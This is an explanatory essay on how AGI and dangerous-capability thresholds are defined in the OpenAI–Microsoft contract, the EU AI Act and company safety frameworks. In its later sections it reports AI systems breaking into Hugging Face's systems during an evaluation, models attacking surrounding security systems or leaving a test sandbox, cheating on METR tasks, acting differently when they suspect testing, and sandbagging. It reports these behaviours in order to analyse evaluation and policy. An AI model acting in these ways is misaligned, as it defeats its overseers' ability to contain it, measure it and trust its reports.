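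## Definitions with legal force: the OpenAI–Microsoft contract and the EU AI Act

Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" in September 2026, but his words had no effect on OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest investor. A year earlier, a formal declaration of AGI could have led to the end of Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue. Because the two companies' rights depended on AGI, they needed a way to tell whether it had arrived. The European Union's AI Act also imposes duties based on what a model can do, but those duties start well short of AGI.

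### Who could declare AGI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 in return for access to its technology, but OpenAI would license only "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the companies' public statements about this limit. The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (Techyes, 2026).

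This is almost word for word the definition in OpenAI's charter, and neither version specifies which humans it means or how much work counts as "most". Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* adds that the economic value of many jobs is hard to define, and that it may be impossible to measure a system's value before people use it. A charter can leave these questions open because it states an aim, but somebody eventually has to answer them under a contract.

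In November 2023, VentureBeat reported that the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit would decide when the company had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licences would not cover such a system. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thought the arrangement unusual but saw no legal obstacle. Three of the six directors, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, worked for OpenAI. That same month the board fired Altman, who returned within days. The definition of AGI stayed the same, but of the six directors who would have applied it, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

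OpenAI presented the exclusion as a way to leave AGI to the nonprofit and humanity. The exclusion also gave OpenAI leverage over Microsoft, which worried that OpenAI might declare AGI prematurely, according to Fortune (2025).

### Profit as a criterion

In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 on a financial criterion for AGI. According to the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. That figure came from the limit on those investors' returns, so it related more to when they would be fully paid than to how intelligent a system was.

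Actual profit is convenient for a contract because accountants measure it under published rules, auditors check their work, and courts regularly settle disputes about it. No comparable rules exist for deciding whether a system outperforms people at most work.

But profit is a poor sign of generality. A narrow product can make a lot of money, as Marcus pointed out with the iPhone. Total profit also grows even if the product never improves. A company that made a profit of $5 billion a year from the same translation service would reach $100 billion after 20 years, and its system would then qualify as AGI under a test based only on profit.

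A very general system could also earn little. If several companies sold equally capable systems, competition would push prices towards the cost of running them. A company can postpone profits by spending its income on data centres. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* noted that when the criterion became known, OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

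The reported wording avoids one of these faults. "Only when" makes profit a necessary condition but not necessarily a sufficient one, and The Decoder describes the profit condition as an addition to the requirement that a system outperform people at most commercially valuable work. If both conditions applied, the translation service would not qualify as AGI because it can do only one kind of work. But a general system with low profits would not qualify either, which would have suited Microsoft because its rights were to last until AGI.

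The word "ability" causes a different problem, because what a system is able to earn depends on future prices, competitors and laws. An auditor can check what a company earned last year, but somebody would have to forecast what a system could earn, and the two companies had reason to want different forecasts. Morris and colleagues also judge AGI by its potential effects, which suits research, but doing so in a financial clause removes much of the certainty that made profit attractive as a measure.

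### Economic growth as a criterion

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has proposed a much larger economic test, with 10 percent world economic growth as the real benchmark, Reuters reports. At 10 percent a year, the world economy would double in a little over seven years. One company could hardly produce that growth by changing its accounting, and it would be good evidence that technology had changed how people work.

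Growth figures wouldn't show that anyone had built an AGI. They cover the whole economy, so they can't separate the effect of one general system from that of thousands of narrow ones, or show whose system was responsible. They would also come late, because companies have to buy a new technology and reorganise around it before their output rises.

These criteria are useful to someone who cares about the effects. A finance ministry deciding when to change its tax system should look at growth and wages, whether or not the machines are called AGI. But OpenAI and Microsoft needed to know whether a particular company had built a particular kind of system, and they couldn't learn that from national statistics.

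### The expert panel

In October 2025, the companies took the final decision away from OpenAI by requiring an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI (Microsoft, 2025). The new agreement also changed the consequences of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. Its exclusive position and its share of OpenAI's revenue would last only until AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until AGI or 2030, whichever came first.

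OpenAI was paying Microsoft about 20 percent of its revenue, according to Reuters. A positive verdict on AGI would have let OpenAI keep that share, about $2 billion for every $10 billion it took in. An earlier verdict would therefore have benefited OpenAI at Microsoft's expense.

A panel is fairer than letting one side decide, but its members still have to interpret the definition. The October announcement did not say who would choose them, what evidence they would consider or how many would have to agree. In February 2026 the companies added only that the definition and the process had not changed.

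Suppose that each company appointed two experts and those four chose a fifth. OpenAI's two experts think a system is "highly autonomous" if it can finish a month's work with a person checking it every few days, while Microsoft's two think it must do the work without any checks. Even if all five agreed about everything the system can do, the fifth would decide who got the money by choosing how to interpret "highly autonomous". Each company would have good reason to study that person's past writing before agreeing to the appointment.

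Choosing better-qualified experts might not help. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* compares AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called an essentially contested concept, a term that mixes description with a value judgement, so competent people keep disagreeing about how to apply it. The paper leaves open whether AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions and claims only that new evidence about what systems can do won't settle the disagreement by itself. If so, a panel can end a dispute because the parties have agreed to accept its ruling, but the definition doesn't contain an answer for the panel to find.

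Other industries also rely on expert judgement. Reuters gives the example of biotech mergers, in which a payment may depend on whether the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug by a certain date. Agency staff have to judge the evidence from drug trials, and others may think they judged badly, although the article calls approval a trigger that nobody can debate. The arrangement works because the agency has published standards and long experience, and neither company appoints its staff. An AGI panel would have had no earlier cases to follow.

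Catastrophe bonds, which pass the risk of disasters from insurers to investors, take a different approach. After a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer and its bondholders spent five years in a legal fight over what their agreement covered. Such bonds have since moved towards triggers that are easy to observe, such as the wind speed at a named place. The gauge may record strong wind when there is little damage, or weak wind when a nearby town loses its roofs. Investors and insurers accept that risk in advance, without treating wind speed as the definition of a disaster.

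### Dates replace AGI

In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft stopped making these payments depend on AGI. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) announced, the revenue share continues through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total cap. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead, and The Decoder reported the same.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | until the panel verifies AGI | through 2030, up to a total cap |
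| Microsoft's licence to models and products | through 2032, exclusive until AGI | through 2032, not exclusive |
| Sale of OpenAI's models to developers through other cloud companies | generally not until AGI | allowed |

A date is a better basis for dividing revenue than a disputed definition, because both companies will agree on when 2030 arrives and neither can bring it forward by announcing a breakthrough. When Brockman spoke of the AGI era five months later, investors did not have to ask whether a panel would agree with him.

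OpenAI had also once intended the clause to keep AGI out of a commercial licence, which a date cannot do. The 2019 agreement would have excluded an AGI from Microsoft's rights. The companies had already dropped that exclusion by October 2025, when they extended the licence to models built after AGI. They did so without finding a better definition of AGI, but one became less necessary because the exclusion had depended on it.

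AGI may still be a term in another of OpenAI's contracts. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, with $35 billion of that to come later. GeekWire found that a "Mandatory Funding Event" would oblige Amazon to pay the remainder within five business days, but the definition of that event is redacted in the public filing. Some journalists suspected that the event was OpenAI reaching AGI. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was not making new deals "that stop when AGI gets reached", which GeekWire took as a sign that it wasn't. His answer doesn't rule it out, since a clause that makes Amazon pay when OpenAI reaches AGI would not stop the deal.

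### Which models the AI Act covers

A law can mention AGI without defining it precisely if nobody gains a right or owes a duty when AGI arrives. For example, the US defence authorization act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, including possible routes to AGI. A committee can start with a rough idea of AGI and refine it as it learns more.

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies, so they need to know whether it applies to them. Its main category for models like those behind ChatGPT is the "general-purpose AI model". According to *General-purpose AI models*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, such a model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and developers can build it into many other products. Models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before bringing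 them to market don't count. General-purpose models are typically trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its own training data, but the definition doesn't require this.

According to Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, one of the explanatory notes that precede the law's articles, the definition should be based on a model's functional characteristics. That makes it capability-based, like several of the AGI definitions discussed earlier. Like them, it is also vague, because it does not list the tasks or specify a reference group for "competently". A model's letters might be competent by the standard of an average adult but not by that of a professional secretary.

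The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give an indicative criterion for the category. A model is likely to be general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ floating-point operations to train it and it can generate text, speech, images from text, or video from text. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers, and the total number used in training is the model's training compute.

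The criterion is a proxy, and the legal definition can override it. For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations only to transcribe speech would exceed the Commission's compute threshold and produce text. But it could do just one kind of task, so it would lack the generality that the definition requires.

### High-impact capabilities

According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), providers of the most capable general-purpose models have additional duties. They must notify the Commission, evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. Systemic risks are those that could cause large-scale harm, for instance to public health or security.

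Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This definition compares models with other models rather than with people, so testers can give a new model and the current leaders the same tasks without recruiting a representative sample of adults or deciding who counts as skilled.

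This choice suits a law meant to cover the leading models whatever they can do, and it doesn't require anyone to decide whether those models are AGI. But it measures how a model ranks against others rather than how dangerous it is. If every leading model were harmless, the best of them would still have high-impact capabilities. If the leaders improved quickly, a model with a dangerous ability could fall behind them and drop out of the definition while remaining just as dangerous. AI companies' safety frameworks instead set levels for particular dangerous abilities.

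Even comparing machines takes time and leaves room for argument. Article 51 therefore presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a hundred times the figure for general-purpose models. The law treats this presumption as true unless someone gives good enough evidence against it.

Article 51 also allows the Commission to designate a model below this figure as part of the category, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The Commission decides using the criteria in Annex XIII of the law. The criteria listed in Prighter's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the compute, and the kinds of input and output a model handles. They also include benchmark results, how well the model can learn new tasks, its autonomy and its access to tools.

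The annex's criteria also include how many business and individual users a model has. A widely used model can therefore qualify because of its impact on the market even if it isn't among the most capable, so the category isn't based purely on capability. A fault in a model that thousands of companies rely on could do a lot of damage even if a better model exists.

### A model goes through the procedure

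Suppose that a company plans a language model with 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and 10 trillion tokens of training data. Engineers often estimate training compute with a simple formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when training adjusts the model. For this model, the estimate is

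6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵

The model's compute would be 120 times the indicative figure for generality. It can also write, translate, program and answer questions, so calling it general-purpose would be reasonable. Its compute is 20 percent above 10²⁵, so the law presumes that it has high-impact capabilities.

The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. Because the company chose the model's size and the amount of data in advance, it may know before training ends that it will meet the condition, so notification doesn't have to wait for a test of the finished model.

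Suppose that training goes badly. In the company's tests, the best models on the market complete 80 percent of a varied set of programming, mathematics and research tasks, and the new model completes 35 percent. The company can send these results with its notification and argue that, exceptionally, its model does not present systemic risks. Although the legal presumption is about capabilities rather than risk, the act describes systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so strong evidence that the model is far behind the leaders supports the company's case.

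If the Commission accepts the argument, the company has to meet only the ordinary duties for general-purpose models. If the Commission rejects it, the classification stands.

A competitor trains a model with half as many parameters on the same amount of data, using an estimated 6 × 10²⁴ operations. This is below the threshold for the presumption, but better data and training methods let the model match the market leaders on nearly every task. It therefore has high-impact capabilities, and a provider whose model meets that condition must notify the Commission. If the provider does not, the Commission can still designate the model. The provider can later ask the Commission to reconsider, but The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.52* notes that it must give detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision.

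The law thus uses compute the way critics of test-based definitions want people to use test scores. It specifies an ability, uses an easily measured proxy to start the process, and allows evidence about the ability to change the result. It also addresses the complaint that a critic can always find some reason to doubt a test. The provider can offer such a reason, but the presumption stands unless the provider convinces the Commission.

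The AGI clause never had this combination. The charter's definition named an ability but gave no way to measure it. The profit criterion added a number, but the reported wording offered no way to correct it if profit did not match ability. The panel could weigh evidence, but only after OpenAI had declared AGI, and no public rule covered what should happen if the evidence was unclear.

### When compute and ability come apart

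Compute is a useful proxy for capability because developers have generally made models more capable by training larger ones on more data. But they also find ways to get the same ability with less compute. If efficiency doubled every year, an ability that requires 10²⁵ training operations today would require only 1.25 × 10²⁴ in three years, and a model with that ability would be far below the threshold.

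Meanwhile the leaders may keep using more compute. If they trained their models with 10²⁷ operations, the first company's model would have used about 1 percent as much. It would probably be much less capable than theirs, but the law would still presume that it matched the most advanced models.

The Commission can change the threshold, and Article 51 mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. But no single number can solve both problems, because lowering the threshold would catch more of the efficient models but also more of the weak ones, and raising it would miss more of both. In the notes to the EU AI Act, lawmakers ask for thresholds that are "strong predictors of generality" and of a model's capabilities and risks. Training compute may not remain a strong predictor, so the Commission should regularly compare it with the results of capability tests.

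The procedure is more likely to correct errors about weak models above the threshold than about strong models below it. Companies have strong reason to report the first kind of error, because they could avoid expensive duties, but little reason to report the second. The Commission depends on its own staff, the scientific panel or the company's honesty to notice a strong model below the threshold. The objection about efficiency is therefore most serious for small, capable models from developers that few people are watching.

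Training compute also doesn't measure what happens after training. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored more than three times as high on ARC-AGI-3 with maximum reasoning effort as with low effort, although its training compute was the same. Tools and memory can make a similar difference. This is a good reason to keep the other criteria in Annex XIII. The European Commission states that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when it designates models that AI agents run on.

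### Why the law doesn't begin with capability tests

Compute is an imperfect measure, but a compute threshold lets a company plan its safety work before it has a model to test. Regulators can check the amount of compute against records of the chips a company used and how long it used them. Testing every model's abilities directly would match the definition more closely, but companies would not know which duties applied until testers had finished.

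Test results are also easier to dispute. GPT-4, for example, did better on the bar exam's multiple-choice questions with a detailed prompt than with a plain one. A company advertising its model will choose the better prompt, but one that wants to avoid legal duties has an incentive to use the plain prompt, allow only one attempt and switch off the tools. It could then truthfully report a low score.

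The Commission should therefore ask how a provider obtained its test results before accepting them. In the worked example, the company's 35 percent would be persuasive only if independent testers had tried hard to get the model's best performance and had tested the leading models in the same way. Otherwise, the 80 percent and the 35 percent would partly measure how much effort went into each test.

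Requiring providers to supply the evidence for an exception helps, but much less when the Commission has to show that a model below the threshold is more capable than it looks. The Commission then needs its own testers, access to the model and enough computing power to run it properly.

Someone also has to decide which tests to trust and when to replace them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* uses the term "definitional sovereignty" for the ability of public institutions to challenge, certify and revise imported technological categories. The EU wrote its own categories into law, and the Commission can change the thresholds and add benchmarks without the companies' permission. To do this well, the Commission needs people who understand the tests at least as well as the companies that want a particular result.

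## Capability thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks

AI companies' safety frameworks set *capability thresholds*, which are levels of a particular dangerous ability at which the company has to add safeguards or stop work. The EU's AI Act instead compares a model with its rivals.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) mentions AGI in its first sentence, as part of the company's mission, but doesn't use the term in any of its thresholds. It covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two levels. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, such as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of threat. OpenAI must have safeguards while still developing such a model, because before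 its release someone could steal it or it could act without permission inside the company.

A system could reach one of these levels and be poor at nearly everything else. For example, a system that was expert at breaking into computers but couldn't follow the plot of a film would be rated Critical in cybersecurity but wouldn't meet most definitions of AGI.

### From a definition to a finding

A model meets the Critical cybersecurity threshold if, with suitable tools, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks "without human intervention". It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

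This threshold is much more specific than outperforming people at "most economically valuable work", but it leaves open how many systems count as "many". In an earlier post on cyber resilience, OpenAI described models at the lower level, High, as able to attack well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws. The difference between the two levels therefore depends largely on how many systems a model can attack and how little help it needs.

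On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the finding came from several days of internal tests and from expert assessments.

OpenAI uses two kinds of evidence to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold. For automated tests, it sets a score in advance that suggests the model may have reached the threshold. It then checks these results through "deep dives", such as attempts by human experts or studies by outside evaluators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and EU rules, explains that some tests can help rule out a threshold, but passing them does not establish that a model has reached it. For example, a model that can't attack known flaws probably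 can't attack unknown ones either, but a model that succeeds with known flaws may be relying on published accounts of them.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concludes that Astra meets the Critical threshold, the first model to do so. Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark of known flaws. OpenAI was worried about contamination, so its staff built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws while completing it. In expert-led assessments, it also found new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

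In this case, the benchmark score prompted further investigation, and the strongest evidence came from real software. But someone still had to decide that success against a few systems showed an ability to attack many. *Path to Astra* also summarises the threshold as working "without a person guiding each step". That is a weaker condition than "without human intervention", because a person could still choose the targets or help when the model got stuck. OpenAI may have unpublished evidence, and it has good reason not to publish instructions for attacks, but outsiders can't check whether Astra meets the definition as written.

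### Why "cannot rule out" is enough

OpenAI began adding safeguards in August, before it had concluded that Astra was Critical. It did so mainly because testers can miss an ability if they use the wrong prompt or tools. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. To get closer to the true level, it tests versions of the model that rarely refuse dangerous requests, with the best harnesses available. The harness can greatly affect results, as it did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

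The two possible mistakes also have very different costs. Let p be the probability that a model has the dangerous ability, L the expected loss if it does and there are no safeguards, and C the cost of the safeguards. If the safeguards would prevent the whole loss, they are worth having when

p × L > C

If L is 200 times C, they are worth having whenever p is above 0.5 percent. OpenAI doesn't publish such a calculation, but the reasoning explains why a company shouldn't wait for proof.

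The phrase "cannot rule out" is weak because nobody can rule anything out completely. A company that wants to be 99 percent sure a model is safe will act sooner than one content with 80 percent, but both can use the same phrase, and OpenAI gives no figure. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, similarly objects that the framework generally doesn't say how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the framework isn't much of a commitment.

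This precautionary standard of evidence makes sense when wrongly concluding that a model has crossed a threshold does much less harm than wrongly concluding that it hasn't. It would not have worked for the AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, because nobody can rule out that Astra is an AGI by some definition, and a mistaken declaration could have cost Microsoft billions of dollars.

### What followed for Astra

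Under the framework, if a model reached the Critical level, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 version did not contain that standard, but OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

After the August finding, OpenAI paused only the internal uses of Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, such as isolated test environments and limited network access. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a broader slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. Monitoring also required more computing power than before,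 about 20 percent as much as the work it monitored.

Besides the Critical finding, an incident a few weeks earlier contributed to the slowdown. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved, and OpenAI had not rated any model Critical at the time. A capability threshold might not have prevented the break-in, because the break-in also depended on what the agents tended to do and how well OpenAI had contained them.

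By September OpenAI had said that safeguards for a Critical model must stop malicious users from developing new attacks, and must detect and contain unauthorised actions by the model itself. OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it limited access to the most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

The published figures show how much judgement the word "sufficiently" requires. In tests where people tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. Astra therefore failed to refuse about one request in twelve, though other safeguards might have stopped it. OpenAI also deliberately gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their task. Sol attempted this in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none.

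Under the framework, a group of OpenAI leaders advises on whether the safeguards are adequate, top management decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests it has described, and judged the results. It can lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, but it must announce the change, remain more protective than the competitor, and find that overall risk does not meaningfully increase.

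These arrangements need outside checks, but the threshold did lead OpenAI to delay parts of its product because of a finding it could have kept to itself.

### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic also uses thresholds for weapons and AI research. Its levels for chemical and biological weapons are called CB-1 and CB-2.

| Ability | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Helping a beginner make a known weapon | High: meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021 | CB-1: meaningful help for someone with a basic technical background |
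| Helping to develop a new weapon | Critical: enables an expert to do it, or does all the work with suitable equipment | CB-2: functionally replaces the rare experts whom such work requires |
| Speeding up AI research | Critical: a superhuman research agent, or progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months | a sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI |

OpenAI also has a High level for AI research, equivalent to giving each of its researchers a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

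Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports the company's tests and risk assessment of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model had reached the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2.

Anthropic evaluated the next version, Mythos 5.2, in a research exercise with experts, and the blogger thezvi quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for reports written with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated the originality of small variations.

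The exercise came closer to expert work than a multiple-choice test does. But participants' estimates of what they could have done without the model are weak evidence, because no group worked without it to test those estimates. Thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 has probably not reached CB-2, but he wants to know what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. Saving 15 days doesn't show that a model has replaced an expert, and Anthropic would need to say beforehand what result would show that.

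The threshold for AI research is stated as a number but is harder to measure. Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on a broad index and now gain 20. The rate of progress has doubled, but if extra staff and chips alone would have raised the gain to 14 points, AI has multiplied progress by only 20/14, or about 1.4. Nobody can observe the 14-point gain, because it is what the researchers would have achieved without AI.

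In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was well below its human researchers and was speeding up work in line with existing trends. METR's outside tests supported this. By the time Mythos 5.2 came out in November, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to three. Anthropic still concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. thezvi thinks that, given METR's estimate, Anthropic had no basis for confidence in that conclusion.

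The estimate was for a different internal model of similar ability, and a single estimate can't show that a speed-up is sustained. But its range includes a doubling, which under OpenAI's "cannot rule out" approach would have been reason to treat the internal model as having crossed Anthropic's threshold. The same estimate would be well short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical level, so two companies could agree about how much AI is helping and still have different duties.

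A company can still release a model that reaches a threshold. Anthropic makes Fable available to everyone, with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). When Fable's safeguards block a request, a less capable Claude model answers instead. This inconveniences some legitimate users. The safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests, although they were triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

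Anthropic has also adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable models, as CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reported on 30 November. The rule does not require measuring how much the model speeds up research, and a fixed wait is easy to check, like the dates in OpenAI's new contract with Microsoft. But the wait is the same length however much the model could accelerate research.

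### Written biology tests and laboratory work

The lower biology thresholds concern what a beginner could do with a model's help. Language models score well on written biology tests, but those scores are a limited measure of how much a model would help someone in a laboratory. A beginner may not think to ask the questions that a model can answer correctly, and written advice can't give them hands-on skill.

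In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues directly measured how much AI models from mid-2025 helped novices with laboratory tasks. Among the 153 participants, 5.2 percent of those with AI help completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it. Random assignment is well suited to testing for OpenAI's High threshold, which requires "counterfactual assistance", meaning help that makes a difference compared with what people could have done anyway.

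The trial provides no evidence that AI helped novices complete the sequence, but it doesn't rule out that AI helped. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed it, compared with 5 of the 76 without AI, so one more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal. A rough 95 percent confidence interval calculated from these counts puts the success rate with AI between about one-fifth of the rate without AI and nearly three times that rate. So few participants completed the whole sequence that this measure could also easily miss help with individual steps.

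Another limitation is that developers had released better models by the time the results came out, and there appears to be no published trial of the same kind with 2026 models. The results therefore don't contradict Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.1 has reached CB-1. But they show why a high score on a written test shouldn't settle the question, and why companies can't rely on slow laboratory trials alone when they release new models every few months.

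### A scale measured in hours

A threshold for working without supervision could use METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model can complete with a given probability, usually 50 percent. The length is how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model works. METR gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the results. It can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

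where P is the chance of success, t is the task's length for a person, h is the 50 percent time horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on half of 8-hour tasks, 80 percent of 2-hour tasks and 25 percent of 24-hour tasks.

A time horizon gives regulators a continuous scale, so they could see a model approaching a threshold and prepare. For example, they could require monitoring once the horizon reached 40 hours, a normal working week. They would also have to specify the success rate, because a model can have a horizon of 8 hours at 50 percent but only 2 hours at 80 percent.

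METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show that even this isn't enough. Sol sometimes cheated by getting a passing result without doing the task as intended. Its horizon was 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Whether Sol crossed a 40-hour threshold would therefore depend on which rule METR used.

The difference is so large partly because the curve relies on failures to show where a model's ability ends. If a model appears to pass most of the longest tasks, there are few failures, and the estimate can extend far beyond the tasks that anyone tested.

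An employer should count a model's cheating on a test as failure, because the work hasn't been done. For a safety threshold, the cheating is also informative, since finding a way around a test may take some of the same skills as finding a way around a safeguard. Testers should therefore report cheating separately from other failures.

A model may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios that Anthropic ran in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain a model. Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of them, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges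 that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model hides an ability during tests, a threshold based on its score can fail entirely. OpenAI calls this "sandbagging" and either uses methods that overcome it or assumes a cautious upper bound on the model's ability.

### Should policy drop AGI?

One reason to set thresholds for specific capabilities is that a system may become dangerous before it becomes general. Hendrycks and colleagues, who devised the AGI score, distinguish AGI from several other kinds of AI. "Pandemic AI" could create dangerous new pathogens, and "Cyberwarfare AI" could run complex attacks on critical infrastructure. "Self-Sustaining AI" could keep itself running and acquire resources, while "Recursive AI" could do all of AI research by itself. A system might be capable of the first two without having most of the abilities of a well-educated adult.

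OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity before anyone had shown that it was an AGI, which supports this argument. To choose precautions, a company also needs to know what a model can do, not just whether it is an AGI. For example, it can isolate the networks of a model that is good at cyberattacks, or filter biology requests to one that could help make weapons.

The opposing argument is that a list covers only the dangers someone thought to include. OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to reverse. These criteria leave out slow harms that can be reversed and harms that nobody can test for. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion because it didn't fit them. It also moved nuclear weapons to a list for further research, noting that nobody could study them fully without classified information.

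The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with the law, covers a broader list of dangers than the company's other list, including both manipulation and nuclear risks. Its definition of severe harm also includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, a much lower bar than thousands of deaths.

A system could also stay below every threshold and still do something dangerous by combining moderate abilities in persuading people, planning and breaking into computers. A general definition could cover such a system even if nobody had foreseen the combination.

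In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed thresholds based partly on a general measure, *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to each correct piece of text, for N pieces,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower value means better predictions. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one-quarter has a perplexity of 4. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and wants to use it alongside other evaluations. Developers would have to show that they could still monitor their models before going beyond the first threshold.

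Perplexity doesn't depend on a list of dangers, and developers can track it during training. But its value depends on the text they choose to measure it on, and it doesn't capture what a model can do with better tools or a better harness. Like the AI Act's compute presumption, it can indicate that a model deserves attention, but not what the model can do.

Unforeseen risks are a good reason to have a general trigger, but AGI is a poor choice for it because those risks could come from systems that fall short of AGI, and people would disagree about when to act. Policy should set specific thresholds for known dangers and a general threshold, well below human-level performance across the board, for starting a search for others. Perplexity could serve as the general measure if it predicts the results of a wide range of capability tests.

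### What a usable threshold has to state

A company or regulator can apply a threshold consistently only if it states the ability, the level, the conditions of testing, who decides, and what follows. An invented threshold for unsupervised software work could look like this:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Ability | Completing new software projects without human help |
| Level | Succeeding on half of the projects that take a skilled engineer 40 hours |
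| Conditions of testing | Unseen projects, the best tools available to users, and no safety refusals; cheating counts as failure but testers report it separately; the model meets the threshold if the 90 percent confidence interval for its horizon includes 40 hours or lies above it |
| Who decides | An independent evaluator, within 14 days of receiving the model |
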